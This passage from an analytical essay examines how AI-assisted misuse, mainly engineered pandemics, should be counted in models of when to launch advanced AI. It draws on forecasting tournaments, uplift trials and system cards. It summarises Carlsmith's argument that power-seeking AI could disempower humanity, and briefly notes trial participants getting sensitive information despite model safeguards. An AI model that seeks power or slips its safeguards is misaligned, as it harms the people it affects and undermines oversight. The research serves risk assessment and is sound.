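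Now suppose misuse and the other extinction risks each run at 0.01% a year. The recommended wait is 46.1 years if delay removes none of the misuse risk and 53.0 years if it removes all of it. Both waits are longer than before because the world is safer, but the gap has shrunk to about seven years, since misuse now doubles the background hazard instead of multiplying it by five. Choosing the wrong one of these two dates lowers the chance of a good outcome by less than 0.04 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction from misuse is that unlikely can reasonably ignore whether it counts as AI risk or background risk, at least in a model that counts only extinction.

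Faster safety progress also shrinks the gap. A rate of 10% a year is slow by the standards of recent models. In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that third-party risk assessments and a government cap could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Putting it into the extended formula, with the original hazards and a launch risk of 20%, gives waits of 3.6 and 5.2 years, so the placement changes the delay by about a year and a half.

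Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Gan calls the productivity of safety research the paper's central unknown and notes that nobody has measured it in units of hazard. So two analysts could agree about misuse and still disagree about whether its placement changes the recommended delay by 16 years or 19 months. Evidence about safety research would do more to narrow that range than a better taxonomy of risks.

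### What counts as background

All of these figures depend on the simplest delay model's moral assumption that only extinction matters. Under that assumption, nothing is lost if everyone alive today dies of old age and their grandchildren carry on. Bostrom asks instead what would be best for people who already exist, and for them old age is the main danger.

Background risk means something different in each model. In the model where 2.5% of people die each year before launch, adding 0.4 percentage points of misuse risk raises the background rate to 2.9%, an increase of about a sixth. In the extinction model, the same addition raises the background rate fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

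The two models otherwise have nearly the same structure. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies the rule

launch when q has fallen to (d − d′) / (L + d)

where d is the yearly death rate before launch and d′ is the rate after a successful one. He sets d′ at 1 in 1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If a successful launch ended death altogether, d′ would be zero and the rule would be h / (L + h) again, with ordinary mortality in place of extinction risk.

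Ordinary mortality is much higher, so the threshold is also much higher, at 18.6% with safety progress of 10% a year. Bostrom's table of best waiting times therefore gives a wait of only 8.1 months for a launch risk of 20%, compared with somewhere between 14 and 30 years in the extinction model. In his simplest comparison, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance that AI kills everyone is above about 97%.

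Adding 0.4 percentage points of misuse to the death rate raises the threshold to 21.1%. A launch risk of 20% is below that, so the advice changes from waiting eight months to launching at once. At a launch risk of 50%, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 8.2, a change of 14 months. In the extinction model, the same misuse changes the best wait by 15.7 years at the same launch risk. For misuse to multiply the death rate by five, as it does the extinction rate, it would have to kill an expected tenth of humanity every year.

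Other choices in the mortality-based model matter at least as much as the placement. With a launch risk of 20%, discounting future years of life at 3% a year lengthens Bostrom's best wait from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best policy is to launch immediately. His doubled-mortality case adds about six times as much danger as the 0.4 points used here, yet many of the recommended pauses stay the same.

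Treating 0.4 points as the same danger in both models is a little artificial, though. A 0.4% yearly chance of extinction adds 0.4 points to everyone's death rate, but attacks that fall short of extinction raise the death rate too. For example, a 10% yearly chance of an attack that killed 1% of humanity would add 0.1 points. So the figure for misuse should usually be larger in a mortality-based model, even though misuse is a much smaller share of the total there. Bostrom makes the related point, in a LessWrong discussion of the paper, that a collapse of civilisation short of extinction also matters from the standpoint of existing people.

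In the same discussion, one commenter objects that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. If the goal is long lives for people now alive and only AI can provide them, the commenter argues, the model was always going to recommend a gamble. Bostrom had already told an earlier commenter that he would not argue this standpoint is correct, and that it may be one component of a more complicated view. The objection seems right about the length of the wait, since the same launch risk and rate of progress give eight months on one standard and decades on the other. The choice of standard also affects how much the placement of misuse matters. People who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival have a strong reason to estimate the avoidable share of misuse risk correctly. That share matters less on a standard that counts only the lives of existing people, because deaths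 from causes such as heart disease and cancer mostly determine the recommended delay.

### Hazards that change during the wait

The extended formula's least realistic assumption is that misuse stays equally dangerous for decades. The best launch date depends on the hazard at the end of the wait, when another year of delay is barely worthwhile, so changes in the hazard over time can matter more than whether misuse is counted as AI risk or background risk.

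When delay removes none of the misuse, the best wait depends on how the misuse rate changes from its starting level of 0.4% a year. If the rate stays constant, the best wait is 14.4 years. If defenders halve it every five years, the best wait is 29.4 years, almost as long as if delay had removed all the misuse from the start, because by then launching would avoid hardly any misuse. If the rate instead doubles every five years, because dangerous models spread faster than defences improve, the best wait is 6.8 years.

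The avoidable share can also change during the wait. A slowdown might prevent all the extra misuse for five years, until developers outside it catch up, and none after that. This would raise the chance of a good outcome from 88.6% to 90.4%, but the best launch date would still be 14.4 years away, because after year five the government faces the same yearly hazard as if the slowdown had never worked. An average avoidable share over the whole delay can therefore be misleading when choosing a date.

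Recent models of pacing let the danger of waiting vary, although the catastrophe they consider is loss of control, not misuse. Gan measures the value of a one-month pause as the future hazard removed by that month's research, minus the hazard during the pause itself. At the start of an 18-month run of rapid AI progress, the research removes about 0.119 of cumulative hazard and the pause adds about 0.002, so the benefit far exceeds the added risk. By about month 16, a pause no longer reduces hazard overall, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the run is left for new safety knowledge to protect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, treats the hazard during a pause similarly. The hazard depends on the frozen capability level and falls as safety knowledge grows.

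The risk from misuse might not fall steadily during a pause. A pause stops the best model from improving, but people can still copy older models or find new uses for them. Safety knowledge that keeps a company's own systems under control may also do little to prevent misuse of a model that a stranger has downloaded. Holding m constant is crude, but assuming that it always falls during a pause would be too favourable to pausing.

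The formula also simplifies by assuming that all protection arrives on a single launch date, so every year before launch is fully exposed and every year after a successful launch is safe. Real protection could come in stages, since AI that speeds up vaccine design or finds software flaws for defenders might reduce misuse years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Each such advance would lower m during the wait and weaken the case for hurrying the launch, as in the example where defenders halve the misuse rate every five years. If a delay also held up these tools, some of that protection would be lost, and an analyst would have to count the loss against the delay even if the slowdown also kept dangerous models out of people's hands.

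## How does the same danger get counted twice, or left out?

In the earlier 16-point example, misaligned AI accounted for 7 points of risk, dangers unrelated to AI for 6 and AI-enabled misuse for 3. Counting misuse under both AI risk and background risk gives 10 and 9, or 19 in all, while counting it under neither gives 7 and 6, or 13. Either mistake would be easy to spot with all three numbers listed, but people who build delay models usually take an AI figure from one source and a pandemic figure from another. The people who produced those figures had no reason to make sure that, together, they counted misuse exactly once.

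### Borrowed totals

McAleese's 2022 report on AI timelines takes its risk estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives rough odds for existential catastrophes over the following century. McAleese compares Ord's 10% for AI with his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. If the last three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 8%. McAleese concludes that AI may be about as dangerous as the other new technologies combined.

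Whether the two sides overlap depends on what Ord meant each figure to cover. His 10% is for "unaligned artificial intelligence", as Hadshar notes in a comparison of forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A model that helps a terrorist as instructed isn't unaligned in the usual sense, so most AI-enabled misuse should fall outside the 10%. The 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is harder to interpret because Ord doesn't break it down, though he was forecasting a whole century and may well have allowed for some AI help with pathogens. On the most natural reading, McAleese's comparison counts misuse only as background risk, to the extent that Ord anticipated it, so misuse isn't counted twice.

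The same danger can be counted twice when someone replaces Ord's 10% for unaligned AI with a broader AI figure. McAleese's table lists Ord's estimate alongside 18% and 5% from two expert surveys, which McAleese describes as covering human-level AI causing a catastrophe or an extremely bad outcome, with no restriction to unaligned AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a range of 10% to 25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him explaining that this combines the risk of something going wrong with the model and the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations and nation states. Anyone who replaces Ord's 10% with Amodei's 25% but keeps the 1 in 30 for pandemics may be counting AI-assisted pandemics as both AI risk and background risk.

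People often quote such estimates as "p(doom)", a term that doesn't even specify the outcome. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean literal extinction and others to mean something wider.

Counting engineered pandemics twice would add at most 3.3 percentage points here, because the overlap between two risks can't be larger than the smaller of them. It also wouldn't change McAleese's advice about a short delay, which depends on how much risk one more year removes and adds rather than on the century totals of 10% and 8%. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by about 1 percentage point, while an 8% risk spread over a century comes to less than 0.1 points a year. The background risk could therefore be ten times higher before a one-year delay looked bad.

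### A danger in neither figure

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. The argument behind the estimate is about power-seeking AI, which is much narrower than all risk from AI.

Carlsmith's argument has six steps. First, by 2070, developers can build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Second, developers have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Sixth, that disempowerment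 is an existential catastrophe. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four steps as 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming the steps before it. Their product is about 14%, and the last two steps reduce it to about 5%.

The third and fourth steps both require an AI that seeks power because of problems with its own objectives. They therefore exclude a scenario in which a model does exactly as asked and helps someone make a pathogen, however many people die. Carlsmith says that the paper addresses "a very specific type of worry" and that AI could lead to existential catastrophe in other ways.

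An analyst might pair Carlsmith's estimate with a pandemic estimate based on past epidemics and laboratory accidents, made before language models could help anyone in a lab. Neither estimate covers an AI-assisted attack in 2028, even if each is sound for what it does cover. The omitted risk may be large. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* attributes only about half of the existential risk connected with AGI to loss of control, although the other half includes more than misuse.

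### Which way the errors push

The table uses the same illustrative inputs as before, with older dangers at 0.1% a year and misuse at 0.4%. The analyst who counts misuse twice keeps the full 0.4% in the yearly hazard and also adds 5 percentage points to the launch risk.

| How the analyst counts misuse | Launch risk today | Yearly hazard | Recommended wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, and delay removes none of it | 20% | 0.5% | 14.4 years |
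| Once, and delay removes all of it | 20% | 0.1% | 30.1 years |
| Twice | 25% | 0.5% | 16.6 years |
| Not at all | 20% | 0.1% | 30.1 years |

Double-counting can make the calculated wait too long or too short, because the extra launch risk is a reason to wait longer and the extra yearly hazard is a reason to hurry. The resulting 16.6 years is about two years too long if delay removes none of the misuse and 13.5 years too short if it removes all of it. If delay removes about 26%, the two errors cancel and 16.6 years is correct.

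Launching advanced AI after 16.6 years lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points if delay removes none of the misuse, and by 1.5 points if it removes all of it.

Leaving misuse out has a more predictable effect than counting it twice. Omitting it from the yearly hazard gives the same date as assuming that delay removes all of it, so the recommended wait is either right by accident or too long. The loss is about 3.4 points at worst. But misuse that the launch itself would make possible belongs in the launch risk, and leaving it out there makes the recommended wait too short.

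### Shares of blame above 100%

An analyst can't avoid both errors by assigning, say, 60% of the blame for an AI-assisted pandemic to AI and 40% to biotechnology, for reasons epidemiologists have long known.

In 1976 Kenneth Rothman described diseases as the result of combinations of causes. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes, explains that the "component causes" in a combination are together sufficient for the disease, and that one disease usually has many such combinations. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses Rothman's example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water causes cholera only when other factors are also present. Each combination is also minimal, meaning it no longer produces the disease if any component is missing. The same case can therefore be attributed in full to each of its component causes.

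Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, work through a hypothetical group with 35 cases of disease. Smoking and asbestos jointly cause 21 of them. Smoking without asbestos causes 9, asbestos without smoking causes 4, and 1 has neither cause. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71%. The two shares add up to 157% because the 21 joint cases appear in both. (The paper gives 61% and 147%, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

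The same thing happens with AI and biotechnology. Suppose the yearly risk of a severe human-caused epidemic is 0.3% without AI and 1.5% with it, roughly what experts expected in one forecasting study. Removing AI would remove 1.2 percentage points, or 80% of the risk. If every such epidemic depends on biotechnology, removing biotechnology would remove all of it. Both shares are correct, but they add up to 180% because they overlap. Entering 1.2% a year under AI and 1.5% a year under pandemics would therefore count the AI-enabled part twice and make a 1.5% danger look like 2.7%.

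These shares aren't fixed properties of the technologies either. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that the strength of a component cause depends on how common its partner causes are. If suppliers refused to sell dangerous genetic material to buyers without a good reason, AI advice would lead to fewer attacks, even if the models stayed the same. AI's share also depends on how broadly AI is defined. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, shows the effect of a broad definition with a deliberately silly example, in which being over 15 "explains" 100% of breast cancer. Counting all laboratory software as AI would similarly inflate AI's share of engineered pandemics.

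Levine's most useful objection is to treating a cause's share of the blame as the share of disease that would disappear without it, as people often do. Levine argues that this means little unless someone can name an intervention that would remove the cause and leave everything else unchanged. For example, reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect deaths differently from reducing it through liposuction.

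Slowing frontier AI isn't the same as removing AI, so the 80% can't serve as the avoidable share. If the dangerous models are already public, a slowdown might remove none of the extra 1.2 points. Each year of waiting would then add the full 1.5%. If the slowdown removed half of the extra risk, each year would add 0.9%, and if it removed all of it, 0.3%. (These figures are for epidemics well short of extinction, so they can't go into a model that counts only extinction.)

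### Looking for overlap in a forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament should be a good place to look for double-counting, because many of the same people forecast AI risk, pathogen risk and total risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of short-range prediction. They made forecasts alone, then argued about them in teams.

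As Hadshar reports it, the extinction question was how likely AI was to "cause human extinction" or to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Like Metaculus's definition of an AI-caused catastrophe, that wording leaves it unclear whether an AI-assisted terrorist attack counts. The teams' written arguments suggest that forecasters considered pathogens both as a danger from AI itself and as a danger from people using AI. One team wrote that many of its forecasters had cited an AI developing or deploying a "super pathogen", by accident or on purpose. Another attributed part of the danger to people using less advanced AI in already hazardous fields, and named war, nuclear material and pathogens.

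These are the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
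| Total risk, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Forecasters' estimates for the listed causes add up to less than their estimate of the total risk, and for extinction they add up to less than half of it. Counting a lot of risk twice might push the sum above the total, but a lower sum doesn't rule out double-counting, because the total also covers causes missing from the list. If the risk from those causes is large enough, it would hide any overlap.

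The medians for separate dangers also don't have to add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters each put a 3% risk on a different danger and zero on the other two. The median for every danger is zero, yet all three forecasters put the total at 3%. The pathogen figures also come from a separate survey, which the organisers used because they worried that open discussion of the subject could give people dangerous ideas, and not everyone completed it.

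Ord's numbers avoid the problem with medians because they all come from one person, and they do add up to more than his total. The risks McAleese lists from the book sum to about 19%, while Ord's overall figure is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. But separate probabilities normally sum to more than the chance that at least one of the events happens, even if the categories don't overlap. Treating Ord's risks as independent gives a combined risk of 17.8%. The remaining gap of about one percentage point isn't evidence of double counting, because odds like "1 in 30" are so coarse.

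The tournament does show how large the overlap could be. Someone who held the superforecasters' median views could double-count at most 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk from engineered pathogens, which is small next to 0.38% for AI. The overlap could be larger with the specialists' figures. AI experts put extinction risk from AI at 3%, and biorisk experts put extinction risk from engineered pathogens at 1%. Adding them gives 4%, but the combined risk could be as low as 3% if the AI figure already includes all of the pathogen risk.

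There is also a hint that the biorisk experts' figure includes AI risk. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, points out that these experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about engineered pathogens overall, but not about the specific routes in the tournament. Their median forecast was zero bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or non-state groups. Williams suggests that they may have failed to connect their forecasts, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI intentionally releasing a pathogen. If they were thinking of an AI release, the AI experts may have counted the same event. This evidence is thin because only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey.

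Disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters is a bigger problem than overlap. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Track records haven't settled the disagreement so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

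An analyst who pairs the tournament's pathogen figures with a broad AI figure like Amodei's may count AI-assisted attacks twice. If the analyst uses Carlsmith's figure instead, the two together may leave out most of those attacks, because the tournament's forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Hadshar lists the tournament's AI forecasts beside Carlsmith's, Ord's and a 5.8% estimate for loss of control of AGI, and explains in footnotes how they differ in scope, which an analyst needs to know to avoid both errors.

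### Can surveys isolate misuse by subtraction?

A survey could ask one question about the risk of extinction from AI by any cause and another about extinction from loss of control alone. The difference between the answers might show how much risk people attribute to misuse and everything else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers almost exactly these two questions.

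One group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. A second group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. A third group answered the first question with a limit of 100 years, and their median was also 5%.

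Losing control of advanced AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have the lower answer. Subtracting one median from the other would put the risk from everything except loss of control at minus 5%. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were large, and the averages differ in the same direction, at 16.2% for the broad question and 19.4% for the narrow one. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey. The narrow wording probably made the outcome easier to imagine by describing a specific story.

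Grace and colleagues found that 73% of the researchers they surveyed thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. That figure can't be turned into a hazard rate, because a respondent might be concerned about something likely or about something unlikely but terrible.

The difference in wording also gets lost when others quote the results. Jones, who counts bad actors as part of AI risk, cites the medians as 5% or 10% depending on the question. The 10% comes from the narrower question, which asks about loss of control.

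A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), has categories that overlap by design. In late 2025, 272 experts answered it over three rounds, in which they could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would, if nobody took extra precautions, lead within five years to a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Their estimates were 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for "weapons & cyberattacks".

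Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both the weapons and dangerous-capabilities categories. They didn't ask for the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the two, which could be anywhere from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, to 42.5%, if none is. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a single "one-in-five chance" of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions. That is about the lowest combined figure consistent with the survey, and the description leaves out purely financial catastrophes.

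The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe each, so those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%. The estimates can still be consistent, because the sum is the expected number of those categories in which a catastrophe happens, and one bioweapon attack could count in several. But a probability can't exceed 100%, and nobody should use a sum like this as a background risk.

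### Counting it once

An analyst can avoid both errors by listing events instead of borrowing totals for "AI" and "pandemics":

1. Choose one outcome and one period for every figure. Ord's estimates run for a century from 2020, Carlsmith's runs to 2070 and the tournament's run to 2100, so they need converting before anyone compares them.
2. List the ways the outcome could happen before launch, and put each event on one line only. "Someone releases a pathogen with AI help" is one line, whether the list files it under AI or biology.
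3. For each borrowed figure, write down the exact question, the date and whether AI-assisted attacks were included. If nobody knows, try the calculation both ways.
4. Estimate the yearly hazard on each line with the delay and without it, and put the difference in the delay model. Shares of blame play no part in this.
5. Set AI-enabled misuse to zero and see what happens to the total. With the epidemic figures used above, it should fall from 1.5% to 0.3%. If it falls by twice as much as the misuse estimate, misuse was in there twice, and if it doesn't move, misuse was never included.

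## How far has AI raised the danger from biological weapons?

The epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5% a year in the last example come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached various levels of ability in biology by early 2026.

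No one is known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help, so analysts can't estimate the misuse hazard by counting past attacks. They can instead use forecasts like these, models that build up the risk from its parts, and trials of how much AI helps people in practice.

### What forecasters expected

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This already includes whatever help from AI the experts expected by 2028, so it isn't quite the risk without AI. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments.

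The experts also thought defences could remove most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept the most capable models closed and hard to trick, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. (That package depends on closed models, so capable open-weight models could undermine it.)

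Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second threshold in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Models have since moved well past the virologists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61% on the virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score leaves out questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's capability rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

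The survey is too weak a basis for concluding that the yearly risk has been 1.5% since April 2025. The experts were imagining a world in which AI beat virologists years earlier than expected, and they may have assumed that AI in that world would also be advancing quickly in other ways. Oddly, their median forecast was slightly lower for AI that enables half of all non-experts to produce a live virus than for AI that does well on a test, even though the first sounds much more dangerous.

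A later survey also points to a lower figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, after AI had matched the virologists. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the respondents were different and the later question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Still, if forecasters generally believed that passing the test meant a fivefold increase in risk, the median should have been higher.

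The answers also varied widely around the median, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so even the 0.3% includes some risk that isn't from misuse.

### Building the risk from its parts

In the GovAI research report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate the risk from one kind of attacker, a person or very small group who engineers a virus. The report starts with the number of people who might be capable of this, then estimates how many would try in a given year, how many would get past the authorities, how often a release would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

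Most of the work is in the first two steps, which differ between groups:

| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus, without and with AI | Would try each year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3 per million, no change |
| People with a science or engineering degree | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03 per million, 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01 per million, 0.02 per million |

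In Righetti's hypothetical AI scenario, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus, AI helps with planning an attack, and nobody adds new safeguards. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%.

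The least certain input is probably the number of people who would try. No survey can measure a rate of 0.03 per million, and if all three rates were ten times too high, the estimated risk would be ten times too high as well. On the other hand, the model leaves out state programmes and other kinds of biological attack, which would add to the total.

The 1.0% here and the experts' 1.5% are close, but the two estimates aren't independent. Righetti drew on data from a forecasting survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey of reviewers. Both figures are also conditional on AI abilities, and a trial can test whether AI has the practical ones.

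### What happened when novices tried

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Without being taught how, they attempted five tasks that together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

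Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. This is no evidence of uplift, but too few people finished for it to be strong evidence against uplift. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial can't quite rule out a 10-point increase like the one in Righetti's scenario, though that scenario concerns a harder task.

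The AI group did better on most measures short of finishing. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the task of growing human cells, its members succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups, however, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants using AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

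AI makes a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also tried with internet access. The models alone often did better still, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

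The two studies may differ partly because AI supplies knowledge but not tacit knowledge, the practical skill people get from doing laboratory work. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that this explains less of the result than it first appears. For one task, the trial's records showed that 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggests that poor laboratory technique was the main problem. But when the researchers checked the participants' notebooks, they found that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%.

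The AI models had often given wrong advice at this planning stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They admit that the people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. But better models give less bad advice, even if they do little about clumsiness, so the trial is weaker reassurance about the models of late 2026 than about those it tested.

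One of the people who ran the trial writes in an essay for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that a trial's results depend on both what the model can do and how well the participants use it. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to look at. Real attackers might also have longer than eight weeks. Other features of the trial could lead it to overstate the danger, since the participants had free use of a well-stocked laboratory and the researchers had turned off the models' safety filters.

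### How forecasters took the news

Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Virologists were the least accurate, expecting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. So specialists overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, after underestimating how soon it would pass a written test of virology.

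After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak for two possible results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group finished, and 1.3% if half of the AI group finished. They therefore thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught. They didn't expect such a gain soon. Their median predictions were that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

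These conditional forecasts are more useful to a delay model than the earlier ones about test scores, because they connect the risk to something close to what an attacker would have to do, and because a new trial could show which one applies.

### What developers report about the newest models

AI companies test new models for dangerous biological abilities before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports the same judgment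 about that model.

The November models seem to be modest improvements. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability but not "Critical", its more severe level, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). SecureBio found mixed changes and no sudden jump in its tests.

In a test closer to real research, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2 (results quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept citing barely relevant papers and overrating the novelty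 of its ideas. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the second threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it.

When a company says its model "could meaningfully help" an amateur, it is deciding how cautious to be. None of these ratings is a hazard rate, so they can't replace the conditional forecasts, but an analyst can use them to judge which forecast is closest to the present.

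### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whether AI's help to novices or to specialists matters more. The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them, as in Ord's account of bioterrorism. A tool that trains them could therefore be far more dangerous than one that makes a few thousand specialists faster.

The case for studying experts is that they would benefit first. They know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong, so by the time AI can carry a complete beginner through the work, it will have been helping trained people for a long while. History gives this some support too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on its biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on people whose use of Claude for biology had worried it. They were scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, which describes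 five cases that the company blocked. (That doesn't show they meant any harm, and a company looking for alarming biology will naturally find a lot of biologists.)

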